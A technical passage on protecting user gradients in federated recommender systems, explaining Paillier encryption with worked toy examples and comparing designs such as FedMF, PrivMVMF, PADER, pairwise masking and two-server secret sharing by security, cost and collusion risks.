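The attacks on noisy uploads and on decoys use gradients that the server can read, but the server needs only the sum of the users' gradients for each item to train the model. With additively homomorphic encryption, each device encrypts its gradients, and the server combines the encrypted gradients (ciphertexts) into a ciphertext of their sum without decrypting any of them. The best-known encrypted recommenders use a scheme from Pascal Paillier's *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (1999).

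### The Paillier scheme

In Paillier's scheme, anyone with the public key can encrypt a number, but only a holder of the secret key can decrypt it. To make the keys, someone picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product n, along with a number g. The secret key is λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, which is easy to compute from p and q but not from n. The simplest choice for g is n + 1. Paillier's 2002 overview, *Composite-Residuosity Based Cryptography*, confirms that this choice does not weaken the scheme, and *FedCAPrivacy* (2025) uses it in federated learning.

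To encrypt a whole number m between 0 and n − 1, the device draws a random factor r that shares no divisor with n and computes

c = g^m × r^n mod n²

where "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n². To decrypt c, the holder of λ computes

m = L(c^λ mod n²) / L(g^λ mod n²) mod n, with L(x) = (x − 1)/n

Dividing modulo n means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied back.

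The primes 3 and 5 are far too small to be safe, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. They give n = 15, n² = 225, g = 16 and λ = 4.

1. To encrypt 3 with r = 2, the device needs 16³, which leaves 46 on division by 225, and 2¹⁵, which leaves 143. Their product, 6,578, leaves 53.
2. To encrypt 4 with r = 4, it multiplies 61 (from 16⁴) by 199 (from 4¹⁵), which leaves 214.
3. The server multiplies the ciphertexts. 53 × 214 = 11,342, which leaves 92.
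4. To decrypt 92, the key holder computes 92⁴, which leaves 196, so L is 195/15 = 13. For g, 16⁴ leaves 61, so L is 60/15 = 4. The answer is the number that leaves 13 on division by 15 after multiplication by 4. That number is 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

If an entry of an item embedding is 3 and a user's gradient changes it by 4, the server can add the two in encrypted form to update the entry to 7, without learning any of the three numbers.

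Multiplying ciphertexts adds the plaintexts because exponents add:

(g^m₁ × r₁^n) × (g^m₂ × r₂^n) = g^(m₁ + m₂) × (r₁r₂)^n

The right-hand side is an ordinary encryption of m₁ + m₂ with the random factor r₁r₂. Decryption removes that factor because r^(nλ) always has remainder 1 when divided by n². This leaves (1 + n)^(λm), which expands to 1 + λmn plus multiples of n² that vanish modulo n². L therefore returns λm, and dividing by λ gives m.

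The random factor is essential because it gives each number many possible ciphertexts. With r = 7 instead of 2, the number 3 encrypts to 28 instead of 53. Without the random factor, a server could encrypt every plausible gradient value and look for matches. It could also identify the unrated items by finding the rows that contain only zeros. With the random factor, an encrypted zero is r^n mod n², and to recognise it the server would have to tell such n-th powers from other numbers. Paillier proved that his scheme hides messages if and only if this problem is hard, and conjectured that it is. The problem is no harder than factoring n, because anyone who finds p and q can compute λ, but nobody has proved that it is as hard.

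The server can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, by raising the ciphertext to the power of the known number, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. The scheme is sufficient for a plain gradient step, which needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication by known constants.

Gradients are usually fractions and often negative, but Paillier's scheme takes only whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. Chai and colleagues therefore multiply each value by a fixed scale, round it to a whole number, and represent −x as n − x. After decryption, the device subtracts n from any result above n/2 to recover a negative number, then divides by the scale. With n = 15 and a scale of 2, for example, 2.5 becomes 5 and −1 becomes 13. Their sum is 18, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 15, and dividing 3 by the scale gives 1.5. If a sum is too large, the result is wrong. In this example,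 2.5 + 2.5 would give 10, which the device would interpret as −2.5. A real n has hundreds of digits, which is ample for the sums. Every device uses the same scale, so it reveals nothing about any user.

### FedMF

Chai and colleagues applied the scheme to matrix factorisation in a system called FedMF. It works as follows.

1. One user's device generates the keys. It sends the public key to everyone, including the server, and the secret key to all the other users but not to the server.
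2. The server chooses starting values for the item embeddings and encrypts them with the public key.
3. Each device downloads the encrypted item embeddings, decrypts them, and updates its own user embedding.
4. The device computes its item gradients, encrypts them and uploads them.
5. The server subtracts the encrypted gradients from the encrypted item embeddings, and the devices download the result for the next round.

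After the first update, the server can no longer read its stored item embeddings. It cannot read individual gradients or their sums either, so FedMF hides more than a system that reveals only the sums. The active attack in which the server sends item embeddings of zero would also fail, because the response would be encrypted. But the operator cannot inspect the embeddings or use them to compute recommendations, so the devices have to compute the recommendations instead.

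The devices encrypt each upload a second time with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections. All the users have the same secret key, so without TLS, any user who intercepted an upload could decrypt it.

Encryption leaves accuracy unchanged except for a rounding error, which a larger scale can make as small as desired. The devices work with decrypted numbers, and the server does the same additions and subtractions as it would without encryption. Chai and colleagues relied on this argument for accuracy and used their experiments to measure time.

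### Rated items or the whole catalogue

FedMF has two upload modes. In PartText, a device sends encrypted rows only for the items its user has rated, which hides the ratings but reveals which items were rated. In FullText, it sends a row for every item in the catalogue, with encrypted zeros for the unrated ones, so the server cannot tell which items were rated either.

Chai and colleagues timed the two modes on a MovieLens dataset of about 100,000 ratings by 610 users, with embeddings of 100 numbers and an n of 1,024 bits. They ran the tests on one six-core machine and varied the number of films. In each iteration, the server applies the gradients of all 610 users once.

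| Films | PartText: rows uploaded | PartText: seconds | FullText: rows uploaded | FullText: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 8,307 | 34 | 24,400 | 91 |
| 160 | 22,282 | 93 | 97,600 | 375 |
| 640 | 49,706 | 178 | 390,400 | 1,479 |
| 2,560 | 83,616 | 335 | 1,561,600 | 5,786 |

Both modes take about four milliseconds per row, so the gap between them comes almost entirely from the number of rows. With 40 popular films, the average user has rated a third of the catalogue, and FullText takes less than three times as long as PartText. With 2,560 films, the average user has rated one in 19, and FullText takes 96 minutes per iteration, 17 times as long as PartText. At the same rate, FullText would take about six hours per iteration on the dataset's full catalogue of 9,724 films, and training takes many iterations.

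About 95 per cent of this time is server work on ciphertexts. The other 5 per cent is probably the work of a single device, assuming that all the devices run in parallel. In the largest FullText test, 610 devices encrypt 156 million numbers in total. If the time covered all of their work, 5,786 seconds would allow only 37 microseconds per number, which is too short for a Paillier encryption with a key of this length because each one takes more than a thousand multiplications of very large numbers. If the time does cover only one device, each device works for nearly five minutes per iteration on a fast desktop processor, and a phone would probably take longer.

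Encryption also increases the traffic. Each number grows from four bytes to 256, because a ciphertext is as long as n². Chai and colleagues put the upload for 2,560 films at about 80 MB, compared with about 1 MB unencrypted, and each device also has to download the encrypted item embeddings. They assumed a connection of one gigabit per second and regarded the transfer time as negligible. At 10 megabits per second, the upload alone would take about a minute.

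As a compromise between the two modes, Chai and colleagues suggested that devices upload rows for some unrated items as well.

### PrivMVMF

Mai and Pang adopted this compromise in PrivMVMF, the encrypted version of the model they had attacked. The server adds the gradients in encrypted form but updates the model with unencrypted numbers.

1. The server sends out the item embeddings unencrypted.
2. Each device solves for its user embedding exactly. Mai and Pang chose this over gradient steps because it needs fewer rounds, and therefore fewer encryptions.
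3. The device picks a random sample of unrated items, ρ times as many as the user has rated, and treats them as ratings of 0 with a low weight. It encrypts the rows for both kinds of item and uploads them.
4. The server multiplies the ciphertexts for each item to get an encrypted sum.
5. The server sends the encrypted sums to a few randomly selected users, called decrypters, who decrypt them and send them back.
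6. The server updates the item embeddings with the decrypted sums.

Decrypting the summed gradients lets the server use Adam, which needs squares and square roots that Paillier's scheme cannot compute on ciphertexts. Devices also no longer have to decrypt the whole model in each round. But the server sees the sums, which can leak information about individuals when few users contribute to an item.

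The server can still see the item IDs, so the sampled items serve as decoys. Mai and Pang's experiments use ρ = 1, so the user has rated half of the uploaded items. Encryption prevents the server from recognising decoys by their gradients, but if the device draws a new sample each round, the server can still compare the lists of IDs across rounds.

Mai and Pang timed the system on the larger MovieLens dataset, which has 6,040 users and 3,952 films, using one decrypter and embeddings of six numbers. The table gives the seconds per epoch.

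| Step | Without encryption | With encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work on each user's device | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| Adding up the gradients | 3.3 | 239 |
| Decrypting the sums | none | 98 |
| Updating the model | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the devices work in parallel, an epoch takes 340 seconds instead of 3.5, and the 20 epochs in the experiments would take just under two hours. PrivMVMF handles ten times as many users as the largest PartText test in about the same time, mainly because its embeddings are much shorter.

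The time needed to add up the gradients grows with the number of users, but decryption time depends only on the size of the model. The decrypter took about four milliseconds for each of some 24,000 numbers. At that rate, a single decrypter would need about three days per epoch for a million items with embeddings of 64 numbers. Mai and Pang suggest dividing the work among several decrypters, which would be faster but give more people access to the sums.

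They call the system lossless, but their accuracy tests do not show this clearly. For existing users, precision was 0.268 without encryption and 0.293 with it, a difference more than five times the standard deviation between runs. Encryption cannot improve recommendations, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way. The arithmetic of the encryption is better evidence that it leaves the model unchanged.

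### One secret key for all users

FedMF and PrivMVMF both give every user the same secret key. If one user passes it to the server, the server can decrypt every upload it has stored, and every later one until the users change the key. It can then recover the ratings from the gradients, as it could without encryption. The server's operator can also get the key by registering as a user.

Chai and colleagues left such collusion to future work, and Sun and colleagues consider the assumption that users are honest hard to guarantee. Sharing one key among millions of users, each of whom can copy it, also conflicts with general advice on managing keys. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises designing a system so that "the compromise of a single key compromises as little data as possible", for example by having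 each key protect the data of only one person or a limited number of people.

Giving the key only to the decrypters would reduce the number of people who could leak it. But in PrivMVMF the server selects the decrypters, so its operator could select accounts it controls. Even honest decrypters would not protect users from a server that departs from the protocol, because an encrypted sum looks the same as one user's encrypted gradient. The server could send a decrypter a single user's upload and receive it back decrypted.

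### Threshold decryption and separate keys

One remedy is to divide the secret key so that no one ever has all of it. In *Efficient Protocols based on Probabilistic Encryption using Composite Degree Residue Classes*, Damgård (2000) proposed a threshold version of Paillier's scheme, in which a minimum number of key holders must cooperate to decrypt anything.

The toy case shows how this can work. Another way to decrypt uses a secret exponent d that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n and 0 when divided by λ. Here d = 16 meets both conditions. Raising a ciphertext to this power and taking the remainder on division by n² = 225 gives 1 + mn directly. For the ciphertext 92, the result is 106, which is 1 + 7 × 15, so the plaintext is again 7. Now split 16 into 5 and 11, and give each part to a different person. One computes 92⁵, which leaves 32 on division by 225, and the other computes 92¹¹,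 which leaves 158. Multiplying 32 by 158 gives 5,056, which leaves 106, so the two have decrypted the number together without telling each other their parts of the key.

This simple split fails if one of the two key holders goes offline. Paillier's overview describes a version by Damgård and Mads Jurik in which any k of l key holders can decrypt. It hides the exponent in a polynomial of degree k − 1 and gives each holder the polynomial's value at a different point. Each holder also proves that it used the right share, so a faulty holder cannot corrupt the result undetected. A trusted party can create the shares and must then destroy the original exponent, or the holders can generate the shares jointly with a more complicated protocol.

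Threshold decryption suits PrivMVMF, where a small group already does the decrypting. It would be awkward in FedMF, where every device decrypts all the item embeddings in every round and would need help from k − 1 others each time. An operator that controls k of the key holders can still decrypt everything, so the protection depends on who the key holders are. Honest key holders also need a way to check that a ciphertext is a sum over many users before they help decrypt it. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a related scheme that has no single key holder and also compresses the gradients.

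Giving each user a separate key creates a problem, because the server can add two ciphertexts only if the same public key produced both. *PADER* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by removing the central server. Each seller keeps its own item embeddings and secret key, and each user trains with one seller at a time. The seller encrypts its item embeddings and sends them to the user's device, which combines them with the private user embedding and ratings. Before the device asks the seller to decrypt an intermediate result, it adds a random number, so the seller sees only a random-looking value. The device subtracts the number later.

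With this arrangement, a leaked key exposes only the data encrypted for one seller. But PADER also uses the embeddings of a user's friends, which the friends encrypt with the seller's public key and send to the user. A user who colluded with the seller could therefore expose those friends' embeddings. The seller also knows which of its items each user has interacted with, so PADER does not hide the rated set from it.

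Chen and colleagues recognise that one user's item gradients would reveal the direction of that user's embedding to the seller, and say that users should add their gradients together first. Their step-by-step algorithm omits this addition and has each user send encrypted item gradients straight to the seller, who decrypts them. An implementation that followed the algorithm as written would give the seller the individual gradients that encryption was meant to hide.

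### Key length

FedMF and PrivMVMF both use a 1,024-bit modulus n, which is too short by current standards. A key has a strength of b bits if an attack on it takes about 2^b operations. NIST rates a 1,024-bit modulus at no more than 80 bits of strength and no longer approves it for protecting US government information. It rates a 2,048-bit modulus at 112 bits and a 3,072-bit modulus at 128. These ratings are for the public-key system RSA, but they apply here too because factoring n also breaks the encryption in FedMF and PrivMVMF.

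Other guidance recommends longer keys. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists 3,000 bits as the minimum that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security sets for 2023 to 2026. Another NIST draft, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, discusses moving on from 112-bit strength. Longer keys would not protect against a large quantum computer, which could factor n efficiently. A server can store today's uploads and decrypt them later if such a computer is built, which would expose any ratings that are still sensitive at that point. An information sheet from BIT, the Swiss federal government's IT office, gives 2030 as the recommended end of RSA in the United States and 2035 as the date of a final ban.

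A secure version would therefore take longer than the published timings. Doubling the length of n doubles the size of each ciphertext. Multiplication can then take up to about four times as long, and encryption or decryption up to about eight times as long. With a 2,048-bit key, the largest FullText test could take nearly seven hours per iteration instead of 96 minutes.

### Packing many numbers into one ciphertext

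Both systems also waste most of the space in their ciphertexts, since they use a 1,024-bit plaintext to hold one number that needs about 32 bits. Packing puts several numbers into one plaintext, each in its own range of digits. For example, if each number gets two decimal digits, the pair (5, 2) becomes 502 and the pair (1, 3) becomes 103. Their sum is 605, which unpacks to (6, 5), so one addition produces both sums. Each range must be wide enough for the largest possible sum, or the excess will carry into the next range.

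For calculations like PADER's, Chen and colleagues fit 17 numbers into a 2,048-bit plaintext, or 22 if they accept small errors in the last digits. Adding gradients takes less room per number than PADER's multiplications. Adding 32-bit numbers from up to 1,024 users requires 42-bit slots, so a 2,048-bit plaintext could hold 48 numbers. In PADER, training on one user with hundreds of ratings takes about a second, and a pass over some 500,000 ratings takes less than three hours.

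Newer encryption schemes based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) pack far more numbers into each ciphertext. CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, encrypts a list of fractions at once. *HE-LRM* (2025), which computes recommendations on encrypted data, reports that a CKKS ciphertext built on N coefficients holds N/2 numbers, and N is typically in the thousands. One operation adds two encrypted lists entry by entry. The results are approximate, as *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Method for Heterogeneous Clients* (2025) notes, but the errors are usually too small to matter in training. No efficient quantum attack on these schemes is publicly known.

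CKKS can also multiply encrypted numbers, but long chains of multiplications require an operation called bootstrapping, which takes about 20 seconds on a single processor thread in *HE-LRM*. Adding gradients does not require bootstrapping.

The most detailed recent timings come from other kinds of federated learning. In *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026), CKKS took about 220 milliseconds to encrypt 274,400 numbers and 55 milliseconds to decrypt them. In the largest FedMF test, a device probably needed nearly five minutes for a full upload of 256,000 numbers. The machines differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of about a thousandfold.

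That study reports an overhead of 6.4 per cent relative to training, and *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports less than 3.4 per cent. Recommenders are unlikely to have overheads this low. The vehicle model trains for over three seconds per round, whereas a device in PrivMVMF needs 0.02 seconds without encryption. The lower figure also comes from a test that encrypted only about 3.4 per cent of the model's parameters, while in a recommender with a large catalogue the item embeddings make up most of the model.

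CKKS also works poorly when uploads cover only some items. The server adds ciphertexts slot by slot, so every user must put the same item in the same slot. If one user's first slot is for film 5 and another's is for film 9, their sum is meaningless. Encrypting each item separately would avoid this but leave most slots empty, and a nearly empty ciphertext takes as long to process as a full one. This may be one reason why packed Paillier encryption was faster in Chen and colleagues' system than fully homomorphic encryption, the family that includes CKKS.

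CKKS therefore works best when every device uploads gradients for the whole catalogue, which also hides which items the user rated. For a million items with 64-number embeddings, encryption would take about 50 seconds at the speed reported in the vehicle study. Bandwidth is a larger obstacle. In that study, encryption raised transmission time from 6 to 117 milliseconds, and a similar expansion would turn a 256 MB upload into about 5 GB per user in every round.

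## Splitting and masking gradients with secret sharing

Paillier encryption takes about a millisecond per number, and in FedMF and PrivMVMF it protects no one once a single user leaks the secret key. Secret sharing avoids both problems. A device splits each number into random-looking parts, called shares, and gives them to different parties. The parties can recover the number only by combining enough shares. Splitting and combining require only ordinary arithmetic on small numbers.

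### Additive sharing between two servers

The simplest method uses two servers run by separate organisations. As with Paillier, the device first scales its gradients to whole numbers and works with remainders. Here it takes remainders on division by 1,000, so −10 becomes 990. To share the number 25, the device draws a random number from 0 to 999, say 731, and sends it to the first server. It sends 294 to the second server, because 731 + 294 = 1,025, which leaves a remainder of 25. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, whatever the secret is, so neither server learns anything about the secret from its share alone.

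Suppose three users have the values 25, 0 and −10 for one entry of an item's gradient.

| User | Value | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | 731 | 294 |
| B | 0 | 408 | 592 |
| C | −10 | 166 | 824 |
| Total modulo 1,000 | 15 | 305 | 710 |

Each server adds up its own column. One then sends its total to the other, which computes 305 + 710 = 1,015 and gets the correct sum, 15. If the servers pooled the individual shares instead of the totals, they could read every user's gradient. *SecEmb* notes that any number of users can collude with one server without breaking the scheme, although they can still subtract their own values from the sum.

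The same method works with more than two parties, but recovering the secret requires every share, so the secret is lost if one holder goes offline.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme needs only some of the shares to recover the secret. It hides the secret in a polynomial, as the threshold version of Paillier's scheme does. If any two of three holders should be able to recover the secret, the polynomial is a straight line.

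To share 25 modulo the prime 1,009, the device draws a random slope, say 400, and computes 25 + 400x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The shares are 425, 825 and 216, the last being the remainder when 1,225 is divided by 1,009. Any two holders can recover the secret, because two points determine the line and the secret is its value at x = 0. For example, the second and third holders compute 3 × 825 − 2 × 216 = 2,043, which leaves a remainder of 25. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret one slope would have produced the same share.

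To require t holders for recovery, the device uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. The modulus has to be prime because recovery can involve division. For example, when the first and third holders combine their shares, they get 50, which is twice the secret, and have to halve it. Modulo 1,000, both 25 and 525 would be valid answers because doubling either gives 50.

### Pairwise masks

Many services have only one server. At Google, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed a protocol for this case. They described it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) and published a full version in 2017. They wanted to train a phone keyboard to predict the next word without showing the server what each user had typed.

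In their protocol, each pair of users agrees on a random number, called a mask. One user adds the mask to their value and the other subtracts it from theirs, so the masks cancel when all the users' values are summed. Suppose the masks are 314 for A and B, 159 for A and C, and 265 for B and C.

| User | Value | Masks | Number sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25 | + 314 + 159 | 498 |
| B | 0 | − 314 + 265 | 951 |
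| C | −10 | − 159 − 265 | 566 |

The server adds 498, 951 and 566 to get 2,015, which leaves 15. Each number it receives looks random, so it learns only the sum.

User B has not rated the item but must still send a masked zero. Leaving the item out would reveal to the server that B had not rated it, and the sum would come out as 64 because B's masks would be missing. Every user therefore has to send a number for every entry of every item embedding.

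Two users can generate all their masks from one shared number instead of exchanging a separate mask for each of these entries. Each user publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key. In Diffie-Hellman key agreement, A combines their own secret key with B's public key, B combines their own secret key with A's public key, and both get the same number. They use it as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which expands it into as many masks as they need.

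The server passes the public keys between phones, so it could replace them with its own keys and learn the masks. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because phones usually have no independent way to authenticate one another. If the server passes the keys on unchanged, it cannot later work out the masks from the messages it stored.

### Users who drop out

Phones often lose their connection. If C disconnects after agreeing on masks, the server receives only 498 and 951, which add up to 449 modulo 1,000. The correct sum for A and B is 25, but the total still includes their masks with C, 159 and 265.

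To prepare for this, each user splits their secret key with Shamir's scheme and sends one encrypted share to each of the other users through the server. When C drops out, the remaining users send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, works out the masks 159 and 265, and subtracts them to get 25.

This recovery step can expose C's value if C's message was only late, or if the server lied about not receiving it. With the message, 566, and the two masks, the server can compute 566 + 159 + 265 = 990, which reveals C's value of −10. Each user therefore adds a second, personal mask and shares its seed in the same way. If C's personal mask is 700, C sends 266 instead of 566, and removing the pairwise masks leaves only 690.

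If a user dropped out, the server may then request shares of the key behind that user's pairwise masks from the other users. If the user's message arrived, it may instead request shares of the user's personal mask. Honest users never provide both kinds of share for the same user.

The threshold t must be more than half the users if the server is honest-but-curious. Bonawitz and colleagues raise it to two-thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four-fifths if it can also read the memory of some users' devices. With a higher threshold, fewer users can drop out before the round fails.

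Recovery also makes collusion easier, because any t users can give the server enough shares to remove both kinds of mask and expose one person's value. With pairwise masks alone, the server would need help from all the other users. In a round of 1,000 users with a threshold of two-thirds, the server needs 667 colluders instead of 999, still far more than the one colluder who can break FedMF.

The extra traffic is modest. For 1,024 users who each send about a million 16-bit numbers, the protocol makes the upload 1.73 times as large. Most of the increase comes from lengthening each masked number to 26 bits, because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can be that long. The keys and shares add only about 11 per cent of the original upload size.

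### SharedMF and FMSS

Ying (2020) applied additive sharing to matrix factorisation in *Shared MF*. The participants are companies such as Taobao and Amazon, which sell the same items to different customers, although surveys describe the participants as individual users.

1. Each company computes the item gradients for all its customers together.
2. It splits these gradients into as many random parts as there are companies. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.
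3. It adds the part it kept to the parts it received, and uploads the total.
4. The server adds up the totals, which gives the sum of all the gradients.

The server learns only this sum, and can isolate one company's gradients only if all the other companies help it. However, the companies must encrypt the parts they exchange, because anyone who can read all of a company's messages can recover its gradients exactly by subtracting the parts it received from its upload and adding the parts it sent. Ying also doesn't specify a modulus. Random decimal numbers from a limited range would hide the gradients less well than shares modulo a fixed number.

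In tests on MovieLens data, SharedMF trained on 50 films in 101 seconds, compared with 223 for a system that used Paillier encryption. With 500 films, the times were 583 and 2,065 seconds. All participants ran on one machine, so these times exclude network delays, which would slow SharedMF more because its participants exchange more messages. Ying does not give the length of the Paillier key.

SharedMF would be a poor fit for individual users, because each user would have to send parts of their gradients to every other user in every round. In the largest setting in which Chai and colleagues tested FedMF, with 610 users and 2,560 films, each user's gradients take up about 1 MB. Under SharedMF, each user would have to send a part of that size to each of the 609 others. *基于联邦学习的推荐系统综述*, a Chinese survey of federated recommenders by Liang, Yang and colleagues, also lists the need for direct communication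 between devices as a limitation.

Sun and colleagues add that SharedMF can reveal which items a user rated to the participants who receive the parts. This would happen if users split only the rows for items they had rated, because the recipients would see which rows arrived. Splitting the whole matrix, including the zeros, would prevent this but require sending the full megabyte to each recipient.

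*A Generic Federated Recommendation Framework via Fake Marks and Secret Sharing* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2022) combines secret sharing with decoy items. Its framework, FMSS, covers several kinds of recommender, including factorisation models and neural networks. Secret sharing removes a weakness of the decoys in FedRec. A decoy can have a gradient of zero, which leaves the model unchanged, and the server cannot recognise it because shares of zero look like any other shares. To read the values, the server would need the shares that other participants hold.

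The item IDs can still reveal which items a user rated. *SecEmb* lists FMSS among the protocols that save bandwidth by revealing the rated items or narrowing them down considerably. If the devices drew new decoys in every round, a server could also compare the lists of IDs from different rounds, as it can with FedRec, without needing a colluder.

### Secure averaging in FedNCF

*Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (Perifanis and Efraimidis, 2021) applied pairwise masks to the type of neural recommender that Yuan and colleagues later attacked. In its system, FedNCF, devices upload updated item embeddings instead of gradients, and the server has to average them.

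Averaging over all users would slow the training. Suppose one user's device changes an entry from 0.04 to 0.047, and a second user's device leaves it at 0.04 because it has no data on the item. The average is 0.0435, so half of the change is lost. The server should divide the total change by the number of users who trained on the item, but asking users directly would reveal which of them did.

Each device therefore also makes a list with a 1 for every item it trained on and a 0 for every other item. It masks this list the same way as the embeddings, and the server learns only the total for each item. On four datasets, this way of averaging raised the hit rate by 0.02 to 0.05 over the standard method. The device must set the embeddings of items it did not train on to zero before masking them, a step missing from the published algorithm. Without it, the server in the example would divide 0.087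 by 1 and more than double the entry.

In this design, each pair of users holds a common seed, and no one holds shares of a user's gradients. The server receives the masked embeddings, the masked list and the masked neural network weights, and learns the sum for each item and the number of users who contributed to it. Perifanis and Efraimidis assume that the server does not collude with users. If the server controlled every participant in a round except one, it could remove all that user's masks. The server also chooses the participants, and there were 20 per round on the smaller MovieLens dataset, so its operator would need only 19 fake accounts.

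Even without fake accounts, a server could run two rounds with the same group, leaving one user out of the second. If the count for a film fell from five to four, the missing user had trained on it. Perifanis and Efraimidis point out this attack themselves. They argue that negative samples would make the result less clear, but acknowledge that a server could overcome this by repeating the comparison over many rounds. They suggest letting another party choose the participants, or having the users check who is in the group before they agree on seeds.

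Masking took each device 3 to 93 milliseconds per round on a fast desktop processor, depending on the model and the number of items. The tests assumed every participant stayed online. FedNCF recommended less accurately than the same model trained centrally. Its hit rate was 0.59 against 0.68 on the smaller MovieLens dataset, and 0.62 against 0.87 on Last.fm music data. The masks cannot have caused this gap, because they cancel exactly. The published upload sizes are probably too low, since they work out at about one byte per number. With four-byte numbers, the item embeddings for the largest dataset would take 1.8 MB instead of 0.46 MB.

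### Checking the server's addition

Masking hides the individual gradients but does not ensure that the server adds them correctly. A dishonest server could return a false sum, or send out embeddings of zero to expose users' tastes. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Matrix Factorization* (Wan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents VPFedMF, a system that lets users check the result.

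It uses a homomorphic hash, a short fingerprint of a vector for which multiplying the hashes of several vectors gives the hash of their sum. In a simplified version, let the hash of x be the remainder when 2^x is divided by 11. The hashes of 3 and 4 are 8 and 5, and their product, 40, leaves a remainder of 7. The hash of 3 + 4 = 7 is also 7, because 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 7. If a server claimed that the sum was 6, the users would compute a hash of 9 and notice the error. The real hash uses much larger numbers and a different base for each entry of the vector.

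A round has five steps.

1. For each item, the device computes its contribution to the new embedding, which is an equal part of the old embedding minus the user's gradient. It then hashes this contribution.
2. It sends the other users a commitment to the hash. This works like a sealed envelope, which hides the hash for now but prevents the device from changing it later.
3. It masks its contributions and uploads them. The server adds them up and returns the new embeddings.
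4. All the devices reveal their hashes, which the server passes on.
5. Each device checks the hashes against the commitments, multiplies the hashes for each item, and compares the product with the hash of the embedding it received.

The check catches a server that returns false embeddings after a round of training, but the server still chooses the starting values.

Wan and colleagues repeated the FedMF tests with 610 users and 2,560 films. An iteration took 297 seconds when users sent rows for every film, compared with the 5,786 seconds that Chai and colleagues had reported for FedMF. When users sent rows only for the films they had rated, it took 18 seconds instead of 335. Wan and colleagues used a different machine and did part of the hashing in advance, but neither is likely to explain a twentyfold difference.

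Verification is most of the remaining work on the device. In a test with 300 users, 640 films and rows for the whole catalogue, each device spent about 10 seconds on masking and 17.5 seconds on commitments and checks. The server sent each user 1.5 MB of new embeddings and about 35 MB of commitments and hashes, because each user needs a hash from every other user for every film. At the same rate, the larger MovieLens dataset, with 6,040 users and 3,952 films, would require about 4.5 GB per user in every round. VPFedMF also can't recover when a user drops out. Wan and colleagues assume that everyone takes part in every round, and one missing user would make the sum wrong.

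The hashes also reveal which films each user rated. A hash has no random factor, so the same input always gives the same result. For an unrated film, the gradient is zero and the user's contribution is an equal part of the old embedding. The server, or any other user, can compute the hash of that part and compare it with the hashes from step 4. Each match identifies a film the user has not rated, and the user has almost certainly rated the remaining films.

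The security proof assumes that hashes of real contributions look like hashes of random vectors, which is false for contributions that an attacker can guess. Adding a random factor to each hash would fix the problem if the devices revealed only the combined factor for all users. The ratings themselves are harder to recover, because an attacker would have to guess every entry of a gradient exactly.

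### Secret sharing compared with homomorphic encryption

The table compares FedMF with pairwise masking, including dropout recovery, and with additive sharing between two servers.

| | FedMF (Paillier) | Pairwise masks | Two servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work per number on the device | One encryption, about a millisecond | One mask for each other user, plus a personal mask | One random number and one subtraction |
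| Upload per number | 256 bytes | About 3 to 4 bytes | Two shares of 4 bytes |
| Rounds of messages for one sum | One | Four or five | One |
| If a user drops out | The server leaves the user out | The other users help to remove the masks | The servers leave the user out |
| Collusion that exposes a user | The server and one user | The server and t users | Both servers |
| What the server can read | Only ciphertexts | The sum | The sum |

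Sun and colleagues conclude that secret sharing requires less computation than homomorphic encryption but much more communication. This is true of SharedMF, where participants send each other full-sized parts, but not of pairwise masks, where users exchange only short keys and shares, and each uploaded number is far smaller than a Paillier ciphertext.

Pairwise masking has a different drawback, the number of rounds it takes. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists five in the Google protocol: users publish keys, exchange shares, upload masked values, check that they agree on who is still present, and help to remove the remaining masks. The consistency check is needed only if the server might lie about dropouts. Without it there are four rounds, the number *SecEmb* gives. A phone has to stay connected throughout, whereas with Paillier or two servers it can upload once and disconnect.

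The work on each device also grows with the number of participants. With 1,000 users, each device has to generate 999 sets of masks. A later version of the protocol, SecAgg+, pairs each user with only a small group of others, so this work grows with the logarithm of the number of users. It also needs one fewer round of communication.

Two-server sharing is simpler and faster than pairwise masking, but users have to trust that the two organisations will not collude. Pairwise masking needs no second organisation, but the operator must not be able to fill a round with fake accounts.

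Pairwise masks require repeated setup. When a user drops out, the server recovers the key behind that user's masks, so the user needs a new key before joining another round. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) notes that agreeing on seeds and exchanging shares in every round becomes much more complex as the number of users grows. It proposes a protocol that needs only one setup, even when the group of users changes.

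*Garland* uses secret sharing in a recommender based on a graph neural network. Its main tool is a secret-shared shuffle, which reorders a list held as shares so that no party knows the new order. The design is meant to stay secure even if some parties don't follow the protocol.

### Uploads that grow with the catalogue

*SecEmb* compares six secure aggregation schemes and finds that two-server sharing requires the least computation and traffic. In all six, however, the upload grows at least in proportion to the size of the model. The table shows how much each user uploads per round for matrix factorisation with two servers.

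| Dataset | Items | Upload per user per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | 1,682 | 0.86 MB |
| MovieLens, 10 million ratings | 10,681 | 5.47 MB |
| MovieLens, 25 million ratings | 62,423 | 31.96 MB |
| Yelp | 93,386 | 47.81 MB |

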